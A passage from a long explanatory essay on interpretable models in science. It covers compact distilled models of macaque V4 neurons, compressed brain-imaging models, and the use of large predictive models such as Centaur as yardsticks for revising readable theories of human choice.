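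A trained model has no such limits, and researchers can query it in ways that would be impossible with an animal. The images in this study have 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 37,632 numbers. One backward pass through a network can compute how a slight change to each of those numbers would alter the predicted response. A researcher can also switch off one component of the model, see what changes, and switch it back on. This is a large practical advantage, separate from any theoretical benefit that queries may have for a student's learning.

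### Choosing the images

Cowley and colleagues recorded from three monkeys over 50 sessions, using a 96-electrode grid in each animal. They trained the large model on 44 sessions, which contained responses to about 78,000 different images, and kept four sessions for the final test. They typically recorded about 50 neurons per session, though some of these may be small groups of cells that an electrode could not separate.

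The team picked some of the images in a closed loop, alternating between recording and training. After each session, they trained the large model on all the data collected so far. The model consists of many small networks that each make their own prediction, so the team ran it on 500,000 photographs and found the ones on which the networks disagreed most. The existing data were not enough to determine the right prediction for these images, so the team showed them to the monkey in the next session.

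They also used what they call gaudy images. They made these by setting each colour value in a photograph to the maximum if it was above the image's average for that colour, and to zero if it was below. Each pixel ends up as one of eight harsh colours. With equal numbers of images, training on the selected and gaudy images gave better predictions than training on random photographs, even though the test contained only ordinary photographs.

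### The large model

The large model has two stages. An image first passes through the early and middle layers of ResNet50, an object-recognition network whose weights Cowley and colleagues left unchanged. The resulting activity then goes into an ensemble of 25 small networks, which have the same design but started training from different random weights. The model's prediction is the average of their outputs. With so few recordings, each network learns some chance patterns in the data, but these differ between networks, so averaging largely cancels them out.

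All the sessions share these weights. Because the neurons may change from day to day, each session has its own final step, a weighted sum that turns the ensemble's output into predictions for that day's neurons. The model has about 60 million parameters in total.

### Scoring predictions of a noisy neuron

A neuron does not respond identically each time the same image appears. Averaging over repeats reduces this noise but does not remove it, so even a perfect model would fail to match the recorded averages exactly. Cowley and colleagues therefore report a noise-corrected $R^2$, the share of the neuron's real variation between images that the model explains. With its terms rearranged, their formula is

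$$R^2 = \frac{\dfrac{\left(\sum_i \hat z_i z_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \hat z_i^2} - \dfrac{\sigma^2}{K}}{\sum_i z_i^2 - (M-1)\dfrac{\sigma^2}{K}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's average response to image $i$, minus its mean over all $M$ images, and $\hat z_i$ is the same quantity for the model's prediction. The variance between repeats is $\sigma^2$, and $K$ is the number of repeats. The first term in the numerator is the variation that the predictions account for, and the first term in the denominator is the total variation. The formula subtracts from each term the average amount that noise alone would contribute.

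Suppose a neuron's true responses have a variance of 1 across images, and averaging over ten repeats leaves noise with a variance of 0.4. A perfect model would explain only 1/1.4, or 71%, of the recorded variance, but it would score 1 after the noise correction.

The choice of correction matters when comparing studies. Cowley and colleagues found that a widely used alternative gives scores about 0.15 higher and, for some neurons, values above 1, which should be impossible.

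### From 60 million parameters to about 12,000

Cowley and colleagues ran the ensemble on 12 million photographs from Flickr and recorded its predictions for one neuron. They then trained a student, a network with five layers of 100 filters each, to reproduce those predictions. Each filter is a 5 × 5 grid of weights that slides across the image or the previous layer's output and responds wherever there is a matching pattern. During training, they repeatedly smoothed most of the filters to make the patterns easier for people to see.

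Next, they pruned the student. They passed 5,000 photographs through it and ranked the filters in each layer by how much their activity varied. Working from the last layer back to the first, they removed as many of the least variable filters as they could while keeping at least 90% of the variation in that layer's output, then retrained what was left. They report stopping when performance had fallen by 5% relative to the ensemble. This seems to mean five percentage points, since the drop from 0.60 to 0.55 is about 8% of the original score.

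They call the result a compact model and made one for each of the 219 neurons in the test sessions. The typical compact model has 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the ensemble. It has roughly 12,000 parameters, about one five-thousandth as many as the ensemble.

| Model | What it learned from | Median noise-corrected $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Recordings from 44 sessions, on top of ResNet50 | 0.60 |
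| Compact models | The ensemble's answers to 12 million photographs | 0.55 |
| ResNet50, the best of the object-recognition networks | Labelled photographs, with only the final weighted sum fitted to the recordings | 0.45 |
| Small network without a teacher | Recordings only | 0.11 |

These scores come from the preprint. In the *Nature* abstract, Cowley and colleagues repeat the 60 million parameters and the 5,000-fold reduction but give no $R^2$. They changed their description of the compact models' accuracy relative to the ensemble's from "equivalent" to "comparable", which is more accurate given the drop of 0.05. The preprint gives the ensemble's lead over object-recognition networks as about 50%, based on 0.60 for the ensemble and about 0.40 for a typical network. *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, an announcement of the *Nature* paper from Cowley's institution, Cold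 Spring Harbor Laboratory, gives the lead as more than 30%, which fits a comparison with the best network, at 0.45.

That lead also depends on which laboratory's recordings are used for the test. On another laboratory's published V4 recordings, the ensemble scored 0.62 and ResNet50 scored 0.60. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from training on their own neurons disappears there, but they expect it to return as the ensemble is trained on more neurons. Even on their own recordings, the ensemble leaves 40% of the real variation unexplained, so it sets only a lower limit on how much of a V4 neuron's response is predictable.

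The score was 0.11 because the five-layer design has about 136,000 weights before pruning and one session supplies about 2,000 images, so the network can memorise its examples without learning what the neuron responds to. The ensemble had also learned from dozens of other sessions and from the photographs that trained ResNet50, so the comparison does not show that a student needs a teacher with 60 million parameters.

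### Shared early filters and a consolidation step

Pruning left nearly all the compact models with the same shape. The first three layers kept about 50 filters each, while the last two typically kept only 5 to 10. Cowley and colleagues call this sudden narrowing the consolidation step. Object-recognition networks usually add filters in later layers instead. To check that the shape did not come from pruning the last layers first, the team reversed the order. The resulting models had more filters, a median of 264, but showed the same narrowing.

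They then compared pairs of models layer by layer, using the activity that 10,000 photographs produced in each. The early layers were much more alike than the later ones, and the final outputs had little in common, with an average squared correlation of 0.11. The models appear to start with a shared set of simple patterns and differ mainly in how they combine them.

To test this, the researchers trained one network to predict the responses of all 219 neurons, using the same filters in the first three layers for every neuron. With just 10 filters in each shared layer, the network outperformed ResNet50, and its performance began to level off at about 50. Fixing the shared filters at random values made the predictions worse, so the filters' particular patterns matter. Cowley and colleagues infer that V4 neurons with very different preferences can draw on the same small population of cells in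 earlier areas, without a dedicated circuit for each.

This inference calls for caution, because some of the similarity between the students may come from their teacher. The ensemble that taught them uses the same features for every neuron, and only the final weighted sum differs. The narrowing is harder to explain this way, since the teacher has no such bottleneck of 5 to 10 filters. In the *Nature* abstract, Cowley and colleagues also report strong compression for V1 and for IT, an area beyond V4 that is important for recognising objects.

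### How one compact model detects dots

Cowley and colleagues chose one compact model to study in detail because the images it responded to most were full of dots. They tested it with artificial dots, varying their position over a grid of 784 locations, their radius from 2 to 22 pixels and their number from 1 to 10. The model responded most strongly to three or four small dots.

The obvious way to detect a dot is with a filter shaped like one, positive in the middle and negative around it. The model had no such filters. To find out where its preference for small dots came from, the researchers switched off one filter at a time and measured how much the response to dots of different sizes changed:

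$$\text{DSI} = \frac{\sum_x \left(\tilde r_{\text{off}}(x) - \tilde r_{\text{on}}(x)\right)^2}{\sum_x \tilde r_{\text{on}}(x)^2}$$

The sum runs over dot sizes $x$, and $\tilde r$ is the model's response, with the filter on or off, minus its average over all sizes. If the model responds equally to every size once a filter is off, $\tilde r_{\text{off}}$ is zero and the index is 1. If turning the filter off changes nothing, the index is 0.

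One filter in layer 4 had an index close to 1, but no single filter in layer 3 mattered much. Ghosh describes this difficulty with one-at-a-time lesions. The researchers therefore switched off layer 3's filters cumulatively, at each step choosing the one whose loss made the least difference. The model was still selective for dot size after they removed 40 of the 54. They found that six of the last 12 perform a simple computation, while the other six seemed redundant or had weaker effects.

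Four of the six filters respond to the curved corners of a dot, one filter for each corner. The other two respond negatively to long, prominent edges. The model adds up the outputs of all the filters at each location and sets negative totals to zero. For a small dot, the four corner responses overlap and add up, and there are no long edges to reduce the total. For a large dot, the corners are too far apart for their responses to overlap, and the long edges produce strong inhibition. A tiny dot produces too little activity for a strong response.

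Overlap matters because of the step that sets negative totals to zero. Suppose each corner response is worth 1 and inhibition subtracts 1 at every location. Four responses that overlap at one location leave 3, while four at separate locations leave 0.

A second mechanism, in layer 4, gives the model its preference for several dots. The filter there has its largest weights around its edge, which favours dots with some space between them.

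The result is a specific proposal about a circuit, which a reader could hardly have drawn from the original 60-million-parameter model. It is not yet confirmed in the brain, because many circuits could produce the same responses. Cowley and colleagues suggest testing it by tracing the connections between visual areas and disturbing particular circuits. They predict, for instance, that a single V1 or V2 neuron connects, directly or indirectly, to several V4 neurons with different preferences.

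### Tests on real neurons

A compact model of a V4 neuron is meant to explain the neuron, so the important test is whether its predictions hold in the animal. Cowley and colleagues trained compact models on data from earlier sessions, used them to choose or create images, and showed those images to two of the monkeys in later sessions. Because the neurons might have changed between sessions, the researchers matched each neuron to the compact model that best predicted its responses to other images.

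They first searched 500,000 photographs for those that each model predicted would excite its neuron most. These drove the real neurons about 2.4 times as strongly as random photographs did. Next, they made synthetic images by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing every pixel to raise the model's output. These images drove the neurons about 2.5 times as strongly as random photographs did.

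Adversarial images are a subtler test. The researchers altered a photograph to raise or lower the model's output as much as possible, while changing pixel brightness by no more than about 4% of its full range on average. The altered images still looked much like the original. Versions meant to excite the neurons raised their responses by 84% on average, and versions meant to suppress them lowered responses by 33%. A photograph can be altered this slightly in countless ways, so the alterations chosen using the models are unlikely to have worked by luck.

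The team also took images that strongly activated a neuron and blurred patches of them. Blurring the patches that the model identified as important cut the neuron's response by 46%, while blurring the same area in random places cut it by 4%.

The models were much worse at predicting how strongly neurons would respond to synthetic images. On average, they predicted about 112 more spikes per second for the synthetic images than for the best photographs, but the real neurons responded about equally to both. Without noise correction, $R^2$ was 0.2 for the best photographs and −26 for the synthetic images. An $R^2$ of −26 means the squared errors were 27 times as large as those from guessing the neurons' average response every time.

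Cowley and colleagues were not surprised, since the procedure could use every weight in the model to exploit any flaw, and the images it produced were far from anything in training. The student was also trained only on the ensemble's outputs for ordinary photographs, although the ensemble's own training had included gaudy ones. Cowley and colleagues suggest training on more unusual images. The models correctly identified what excites a neuron but not how strongly. Anyone who can query a model without limit can easily go beyond the inputs for which its outputs are reliable, and only new recordings will reveal the error.

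### Digital twins of visual cortex

In neuroscience, a digital twin is a model that predicts the responses of particular recorded neurons. Researchers can run experiments on it that would take too long in an animal, then test the most promising results in the laboratory. The search through 500,000 photographs is one such experiment.

Like the compact models in *Nature*, the recent network models in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describe single neurons in macaque visual cortex, including both V1 and V4. For V1, the researchers use the activity of one layer of a pretrained network. They then learn the location of each neuron's receptive field, the small part of the visual field to which it responds. During training, the model samples positions around its current estimate and gradually settles on the best one.

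Researchers can use a twin with 60 million parameters to find images that excite a neuron without understanding how the model works, provided its predictions hold up in the animal. They need to compress it when they also want to know how an image leads to a response. Abbasi-Asl and Yu made this case in a conference abstract, *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4* (2020). They noted that researchers were interpreting V4 neurons through models with hundreds of filters, which made it hard to present a short list of the patterns that matter to each neuron.

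Most twins of this kind are also limited in what they simulate. Cowley's models predict the average number of spikes in a tenth of a second after a still image appears. They omit attention, eye movements and adaptation, all of which affect real V4 neurons. In WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, an NPR radio report, the neuroscientist Mitya Chklovskii, who was not involved in the study, points out that living brains receive something closer to video, with the same face appearing at different times and places.

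### Compressed models of brain imaging

Researchers have also compressed models of human brain scans, with more modest results. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues (2025) used two collections of scans from six people who watched hours of film clips. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. To predict a voxel's signal, the researchers fed each film frame to AlexNet, an object-recognition network with 61 million weights, and fitted a weighted sum of the network's activity.

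Two of the three methods pruned AlexNet without distillation, meaning they removed parts of the network itself and did not train a student on its answers. One removed whole filters, starting with those that contributed least, until accuracy on held-back data had dropped by 2%. The other deleted individual weights close to zero and made the remaining ones share values, which reduced the total to 2.25 million, 27 times fewer than before. The third method left AlexNet unchanged but restricted each voxel's model to the part of the picture that best predicted that voxel's response.

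Kamali and colleagues report that 33.8 million weights remain after filter removal, which is hard to reconcile with their layer-by-layer counts. They removed filters only from the first five layers, which together hold just over 2 million of the 61 million weights, so the true saving is probably much smaller.

The compressed models kept most of the original's accuracy. In a region that responds to faces, the model with deleted weights was 3% less accurate, and in V1 the model with a restricted visible area was 10% less accurate. The compressed models were usually slightly better at a different task, using the brain signal to identify which of 598 clips a person had been watching. In one dataset the original model identified 91% of the clips, and the three compressed versions identified between 90.6% and 93%.

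The more relevant finding for interpretation is that, in most brain areas, compression made the images a voxel seems to prefer more alike. Kamali and colleagues ran 10,000 photographs through each model and took the ten with the highest predicted response. If a voxel responds to curved shapes, for example, those ten images should have something in common. To test this, they measured how strongly the images' features in AlexNet correlated with each other. Removing filters raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.07 in eight of nine brain areas and made almost no difference in the ninth. Removing the same number of filters at random gave less consistent images in the early visual areas, so the choice of filters mattered there.

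These gains are small, and a more consistent set of images is not necessarily more accurate. In V4, the original and compressed models agreed on only 41% of a voxel's top 50 images, even though they predicted its signal about equally well. A researcher's account of what the voxel responds to would therefore depend partly on which model they used. The compressed model also still has millions of weights, far too many for a person to read.

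### One model per neuron

The 5,000-fold reduction compares the ensemble, which predicts every neuron, with a compact V4 model of just one. All 219 compact models together have about 2.6 million parameters, only about 23 times fewer than the ensemble. The network with shared early filters is smaller still. With 50 filters in each shared layer, its published design has about 30,000 shared weights and another 884 for each neuron, or about 220,000 for all 219. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work* notes that nobody knows whether compression will work for the full variety of millions of cortical cells.

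Sources differ on the size of a single compact model. The preprint's ratio implies about 12,000 parameters, WBHM gives 10,000, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory says the model is about a thousandth the size of the original. The laboratory may be counting filters, since 150,000 divided by 164 is a little over 900.

Whichever figure is right, nobody can hold that many numbers in mind, and a compact model is still a neural network rather than a short formula or a decision tree. But a large part of it can be viewed as pictures. Each filter in the last layer has a 28 × 28 map of the locations that count towards the response, so a model with 5 to 10 such filters has roughly 4,000 to 8,000 of its parameters in these maps. Cowley and colleagues can fit all of a model's filters into one diagram. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Matthew Smith, one of the study's senior researchers, says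 that models of this size help scientists gain intuition and develop hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

The researchers still had to use artificial stimuli, devise a special index and remove dozens of filters in sequence to understand the dot detector. They had picked that model because its preference was easy to recognise. It is less clear what to look for in the many neurons whose preferred images fit no obvious description.

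## The large model as a yardstick for hand-written theories

Instead of compressing the large model, a researcher can write the readable theory by hand and use the model to find where the theory falls short. If the model predicts some choices much better than the theory does, those choices probably follow a pattern that the theory lacks, and the researcher can look for that pattern and add it. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) named this procedure in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. In machine learning, regret is the loss that a better decision would have avoided, and this method focuses on the errors that a better theory would avoid.

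### Errors that a theory could avoid

The usual way to improve a theory is to collect the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data and see what they have in common. This works poorly for human choices because they are partly unpredictable, so a large error may be due to chance alone.

Suppose people choose option 1 with probability 0.70 in problem A and 0.50 in problem B, and a theory predicts 0.50 for both. Each choice counts as 1 or 0, so the theory is off by 0.5 every time in both problems. A large model that has learned the true probabilities predicts 0.70 and 0.50. Its predictions differ from the theory's by 0.20 in A and by nothing in B, so the theory could be improved only on A.

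Squared errors give the same answer. The theory's average squared error is 0.25 in both problems. In A, 0.21 of this is noise that no theory can remove, and the remaining 0.04 is the square of the gap. In B, all of it is noise.

Agrawal and colleagues put this in general form. Write $f^*$ for the true pattern behind the data, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise, and, as before, $y$ for the data, $f$ for the large model and $g$ for the theory. Then

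$$\mathbb E\big[(y-g)^2\big] = \mathbb E\big[(f^*-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

$$\mathbb E\big[(f-g)^2\big] = \mathbb E\big[(f^*-g)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb E\big[(f^*-g)(f-f^*)\big] + \mathbb E\big[(f-f^*)^2\big]$$

The researcher wants to know the first term on the right, the theory's true error. Comparing the theory with the data adds noise to this error, while comparing it with the large model adds the large model's own errors. The middle term is positive if the two models tend to err in opposite directions, which makes the theory's error look larger, and negative if they tend to err in the same direction, which makes it look smaller. The large model is the better guide when the two extra terms add up to less than $\sigma^2$. More training data usually shrinks the large model's errors but does not change $\sigma^2$.

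More data can make the usual method worse, because a larger collection of problems contains more extreme results that occur by chance. If ten people answer each of 1,000 problems by tossing a coin, nine or ten of them will pick option 1 in about 11 problems, and option 2 in another 11. A researcher who sorts the problems by how far the theory's prediction was off will find those 22 at the top of the list, even though the prediction of 50% was right.

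In a simulation with a known curve and added noise, a neural network became the better guide once its error fell below the noise. Nobody knows the true curve for human choices, so Agrawal and colleagues rely on the network once it predicts better than the theory. This test is looser than the formula requires, because it suggests that the network is closer to the truth than the theory is, but not that the network's errors are smaller than the noise.

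### Moral dilemmas on the road

Agrawal and colleagues' main example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors decided whom a driverless car should kill. The experiment collected roughly 40 million decisions, and they used the 15,226,477 in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups drew on twenty types of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs.

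Their starting theory gives each group a value:

$$v = \sum_i u_i\, l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m\, r_m$$

Here $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ in the group and $u_i is the value of each one. The second sum covers moral principles, where $r_m$ is 1 if principle $m$ applies to the group and $\lambda_m$ is its strength. The theory began with two principles, which penalize a group if saving it requires the car to swerve or if the group is crossing illegally. The higher a group's total value, the more likely people are to save it. If the two groups' totals are 2 and 1, the theory predicts that people save the first group 73% of the time. The theory has 22 parameters. The neural network used as the yardstick has more than 3,000, and it outperformed the theory only once the dataset was large.

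The theory's prediction differed most from the raw data in a dilemma where a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. In the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the humans. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues checked 44 similar dilemmas and found that between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans in each, so the theory was probably right and the data wrong. They call the data noisy, but chance is very unlikely to explain this result if the 649 answers were independent. A recording fault or a visitor who answered many times seems more likely. The faulty data did not distort the network's prediction much, because the network was also trained on the other dilemmas.

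The biggest gaps between the theory and the network came in dilemmas where the car was heading for a human crossing illegally and could swerve to hit an animal crossing legally. Most people swerved, but the theory often predicted that they would not, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in worth between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that people prefer to save humans over animals whatever the circumstances. The next group of gaps suggested a similar rule for young people over old. The designers of the Moral Machine had deliberately varied these two contrasts and four others, such as men against women, so the revised theory included all six.

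An automatic search would have struggled to find such rules, because a rule about humans and animals depends on all twenty character types at once, and the dataset allows more than 11,000 combinations of even three features. Agrawal and colleagues went through four rounds of revision, and the later rounds added combinations of rules and contrasts such as doctors against other people.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly | AIC (lower is better) |
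|---|---|---|
| Worth of the characters only | 71.9% | 1.161 |
| Starting theory | 75.6% | 1.052 |
| After round 1 | 76.0% | 1.021 |
| After round 2 | 76.4% | 1.019 |
| After round 3 | 76.4% | 1.003 |
| After round 4 | 76.8% | 0.999 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.999 |

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, measures how improbable the real choices are under a model and adds a penalty for each parameter. The final theory matches the network on both measures, and a person can read every rule and weight in it. It is only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the starting theory, so the new rules matter more for understanding moral judgement than for prediction. The network may also have missed something, because predicting the majority answer to each dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, although this figure is too high because the majorities are calculated from the same answers being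 predicted.

The revisions also suggested three effects, which Agrawal and colleagues tested in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. When people chose between a human and a dog, they saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans, and all 18 comparisons were significant. People also seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally, unless an adult was with them. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons where the researchers expected no difference showed none. At crossings without a signal, when the car was heading for someone whom participants valued less, such as a man rather than a woman, they treated that person almost as if he were crossing illegally. All eight predictions of this effect held. These experiments are the strongest evidence for the method, because the effects appeared in answers that neither the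 network nor the theory had been fitted to.

### Risky choice

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on choices between gambles. They also trained neural networks that had to take the form of a psychological theory.

The formula for valuing lotteries from the first section illustrates such a constraint. A network can keep the formula's weighted sum but replace the power $\alpha$ with a learned curve that turns prizes into values. The curve can take any shape that fits the choices, and a researcher can still plot it and see, for instance, how quickly the value of extra money declines.

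Peterson and colleagues report that their networks rediscovered established theories from the data, which is a useful check on the method. They also developed a more accurate theory that kept the insights of the earlier ones. But the approach depends on a very large experiment on a single kind of choice, which few researchers can afford.

### Centaur as a ready-made yardstick

Centaur, the language model that Ghosh likened to a map as large as the kingdom, could remove the need for such an experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They made it by further training Llama 3.1, a general language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, which contains transcripts from 160 psychological experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions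 and then each trial in ordinary words, so Centaur predicts a person's next choice from the task and everything that person has done so far. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it also predicted choices well when the cover story or the task was changed.

Binz, Akata and colleagues then used Centaur as a yardstick in a study with fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a large model of that task. Participants saw two products that four experts had each approved or rejected, and chose the one they thought was better. They knew each expert's reliability, which ranged from 60% to 90%.

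The original study considered three strategies people might use: counting the approvals, weighting them by the experts' reliability, or following the best expert who distinguishes between the products (take-the-best). Given the participants' choices, DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers, produced a combined strategy of counting approvals and using the best expert to break ties. This explained the choices better than any of the original three, with an AIC of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better).

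The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the combined rule did not. In one, the experts with 80% and 70% reliability approved product A, and only the 90% expert approved product B. The participant chose B, although A had more approvals. In all the other choices in this group, people also preferred the product that had fewer approvals but the support of a better expert. The researchers therefore replaced the tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of counting and take-the-best. The AIC fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and the new rule can still be stated in one sentence.

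### Automating the revisions

A person still had to find the pattern in those choices. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, gave this job to a language model, Qwen3-32B, for the same task. They started from each of the three original strategies, written as a short program, and fitted it to each participant's choices. They then listed every trial where Centaur had given the participant's actual choice a probability at least about 5% higher than the program had, such as 0.80 against 0.76. Qwen3-32B received the list and the program and wrote a better program. The researchers ran this cycle five times, and repeated the whole process ten times for each starting strategy.

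The final programs had an average AIC of 80.72, with a standard deviation of 17.05, and the best reached 71.73. Binz, Rmus and colleagues describe this as prediction at the noise ceiling, meaning the best that any model could achieve. But their benchmark is Centaur, and the best program did slightly better than Centaur, so Centaur's performance cannot be the ceiling. They also used the same participants' data to revise the programs and to score them. AIC penalises extra parameters but does not correct for trying many programs and keeping the best.

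The list of trials is also a biased sample. In problem A from the start of this section, 70 of 100 people choose option 1. If Centaur gives that option a probability of 0.70 and a theory gives it 0.50, Centaur predicts those 70 choices better than the theory and the other 30 worse. Only the 70 go on the list, so in the data given to Qwen3-32B, everybody would appear to choose option 1. Refitting the new program to all the choices should correct the size of the effect. Binz, Rmus and colleagues say that harder tasks may also require giving the language model other feedback, such as examples that the theory already predicts correctly.

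The automated search and the *Nature* paper also ended with different accounts of the same behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues conclude that people combine simple rules and do not weight all the evidence by its reliability. The best automated program moves between take-the-best and weighting all the evidence by its reliability. But the automated study codes take-the-best as weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for the four experts, and counting approvals amounts to equal weights. Averaging these two rules produces another set of weights, so the disagreement may largely be about how steeply people's trust falls from the best expert to the worst. Comparing them with Centaur cannot settle this, because both accounts fit the behaviour about as well as Centaur does.

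### Does Centaur explain anything?

Many cognitive scientists object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of the mind must propose mechanisms and that Centaur proposes none. They add that a real theory rules out some possible behavior. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Orr and colleagues expect that Centaur could learn to predict such people as easily as real ones. If Centaur's predictions failed, nobody would know whether to blame the training data, the fine-tuning or the type of network. Still, they praise Psych-101 and recommend using Centaur for practical predictions.

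Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, make a related argument about the "ascription fallacy", their term for inferring human-like processes from human-like outputs. They compared Centaur with what cognitive theories require for the two-stage task, which Ji-An and colleagues also used. Centaur met only the requirement to keep earlier events available, which carries a sixth of the weight. It does not update itself after each reward, its memory has no human-like limit, and it has no explicit step that combines the chance of reaching a state with the value of that state.

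Da Pelo and colleagues also gave five other language models information about how rewards work in the task and asked them to predict 300 human decisions. Without fine-tuning on Psych-101, the models fitted the choices about as well as Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues say the scores are not strictly comparable, because they estimated each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times. They also used the setting at which a model should always give its most likely answer, so the small variation between repeats may be a poor measure of the model's confidence.

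Binz, Akata and colleagues had anticipated some of this opposition. They recall an old warning that established researchers would attack any unified model of the mind. They also recall an old proposal to judge such models fairly with a "cognitive decathlon" of ten experiments. By their count, Centaur has won the equivalent of 16 decathlons. Orr and colleagues reply that Centaur was not compared with the established cognitive architectures, which are general simulations of the mind with explicit parts for memory and learning. The two sides do not differ much on the main point, because the *Nature* paper leaves translating Centaur into a unified theory to future research.

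None of this rules Centaur out as a yardstick. It has to predict choices accurately, and the readable theory can supply the mechanism. If other language models predict as well as Centaur, researchers have more yardsticks to choose from. Evidence that Centaur predicts accurately for the wrong reasons would be more damaging.

### What Centaur's predictions rest on

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, looked for such evidence by removing the information a person would need to do the task. In transcripts of the four tasks that Centaur fits best, they either left out the instructions, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, or removed everything except the participant's responses.

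Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the responses. Its predictions were significantly better with the original transcripts, so it also uses the rest of the text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

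The misleading order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the transcripts still showed people pressing other keys. Ignoring the order therefore helps a model predict what comes next in a transcript. The version with only the responses is more troubling, since nothing in it reveals what the choices were about.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, asked whether Centaur behaves like a person when it makes the choices itself. A model can predict people's choices well without behaving like them. In reversal learning, where the better option changes, a model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right on most trials, but if it made the choices itself, it would stay with one option forever.

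Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than the original Llama did, but adapted less well when it played the game itself, and in some runs it never switched. In a second task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur did not, although the task was in its training data and its predictions were about as good as a specialised model's. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, it did worse than a specialised model at both predicting and playing.

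Other critics found failures outside choice tasks. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that it behaves this way because it lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. A researcher could still use Centaur to study product choices, but it would be a poor yardstick for theories of memory.

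### When the yardstick is wrong

An inaccurate large model can lead researchers to look for patterns that do not exist. Suppose it predicts 0.70 in problem B, where people choose at random and the theory predicts 0.50. A researcher might invent a rule to explain the gap of 0.20. Comparing the revised theory with human choices can expose this mistake, because changing the prediction to 0.70 raises the theory's average squared error in B from 0.25 to 0.29. In the studies of moral dilemmas and product ratings, the researchers scored every revised theory against real choices.

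A pattern that the large model has missed is harder to notice. If the model predicts 0.50 in problem A, as the theory does, nothing prompts the researcher to look at A again. A theory that matches the large model may therefore still be incomplete. A second large model with different weaknesses could reveal some of what the first one missed.

The large model can also be right for reasons unrelated to the theory's subject. If Centaur predicts a choice because the participant tends to press the same key twice, the gap reflects a real habit, but one that a theory of how people weigh expert opinions need not include. Agrawal and colleagues rely on human judgement to catch such cases. They mention medical networks with the scanner problem described in the first section, and argue that a researcher who has to put each new rule into words will notice when a rule makes no psychological sense. The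 automated method drops this check, although a researcher can still apply it at the end because the programs it produces are short.

A ready-made yardstick is most useful in small studies, but it is also hardest to check there. Researchers can trust Centaur over the data only if its errors on a task are smaller than the noise, which is difficult to tell with fewer than 100 participants. They can get around this by collecting new choices only on the problems where Centaur and the theory disagree, which takes far fewer participants than training a large model for the task.

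## Whether the small model needs a large teacher

Someone who wants to understand a particular large model has to start from that model, but researchers disagree about whether to start from a large model when the goal is to understand the world. Some hold that if a simple, accurate model exists, people should fit it to the data directly. Others reply that such a model may exist and still be almost impossible to find from the data alone, so it can make sense to train a large model first and use its answers to find the small one.

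### Fitting the readable model directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for building readable models from the start. She disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of arrests, and analysts have prepared the data well, she often finds no significant difference in accuracy between neural networks and much simpler models.

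Her best-known example is predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS, which is based on more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS searched the data for short lists of rules and found one with three rules. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison leaves open whether a large learned model would do better. But Rudin cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones predicted rearrest about equally well.

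She adds that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and refitting. In the end, the most accurate models were simple.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

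$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

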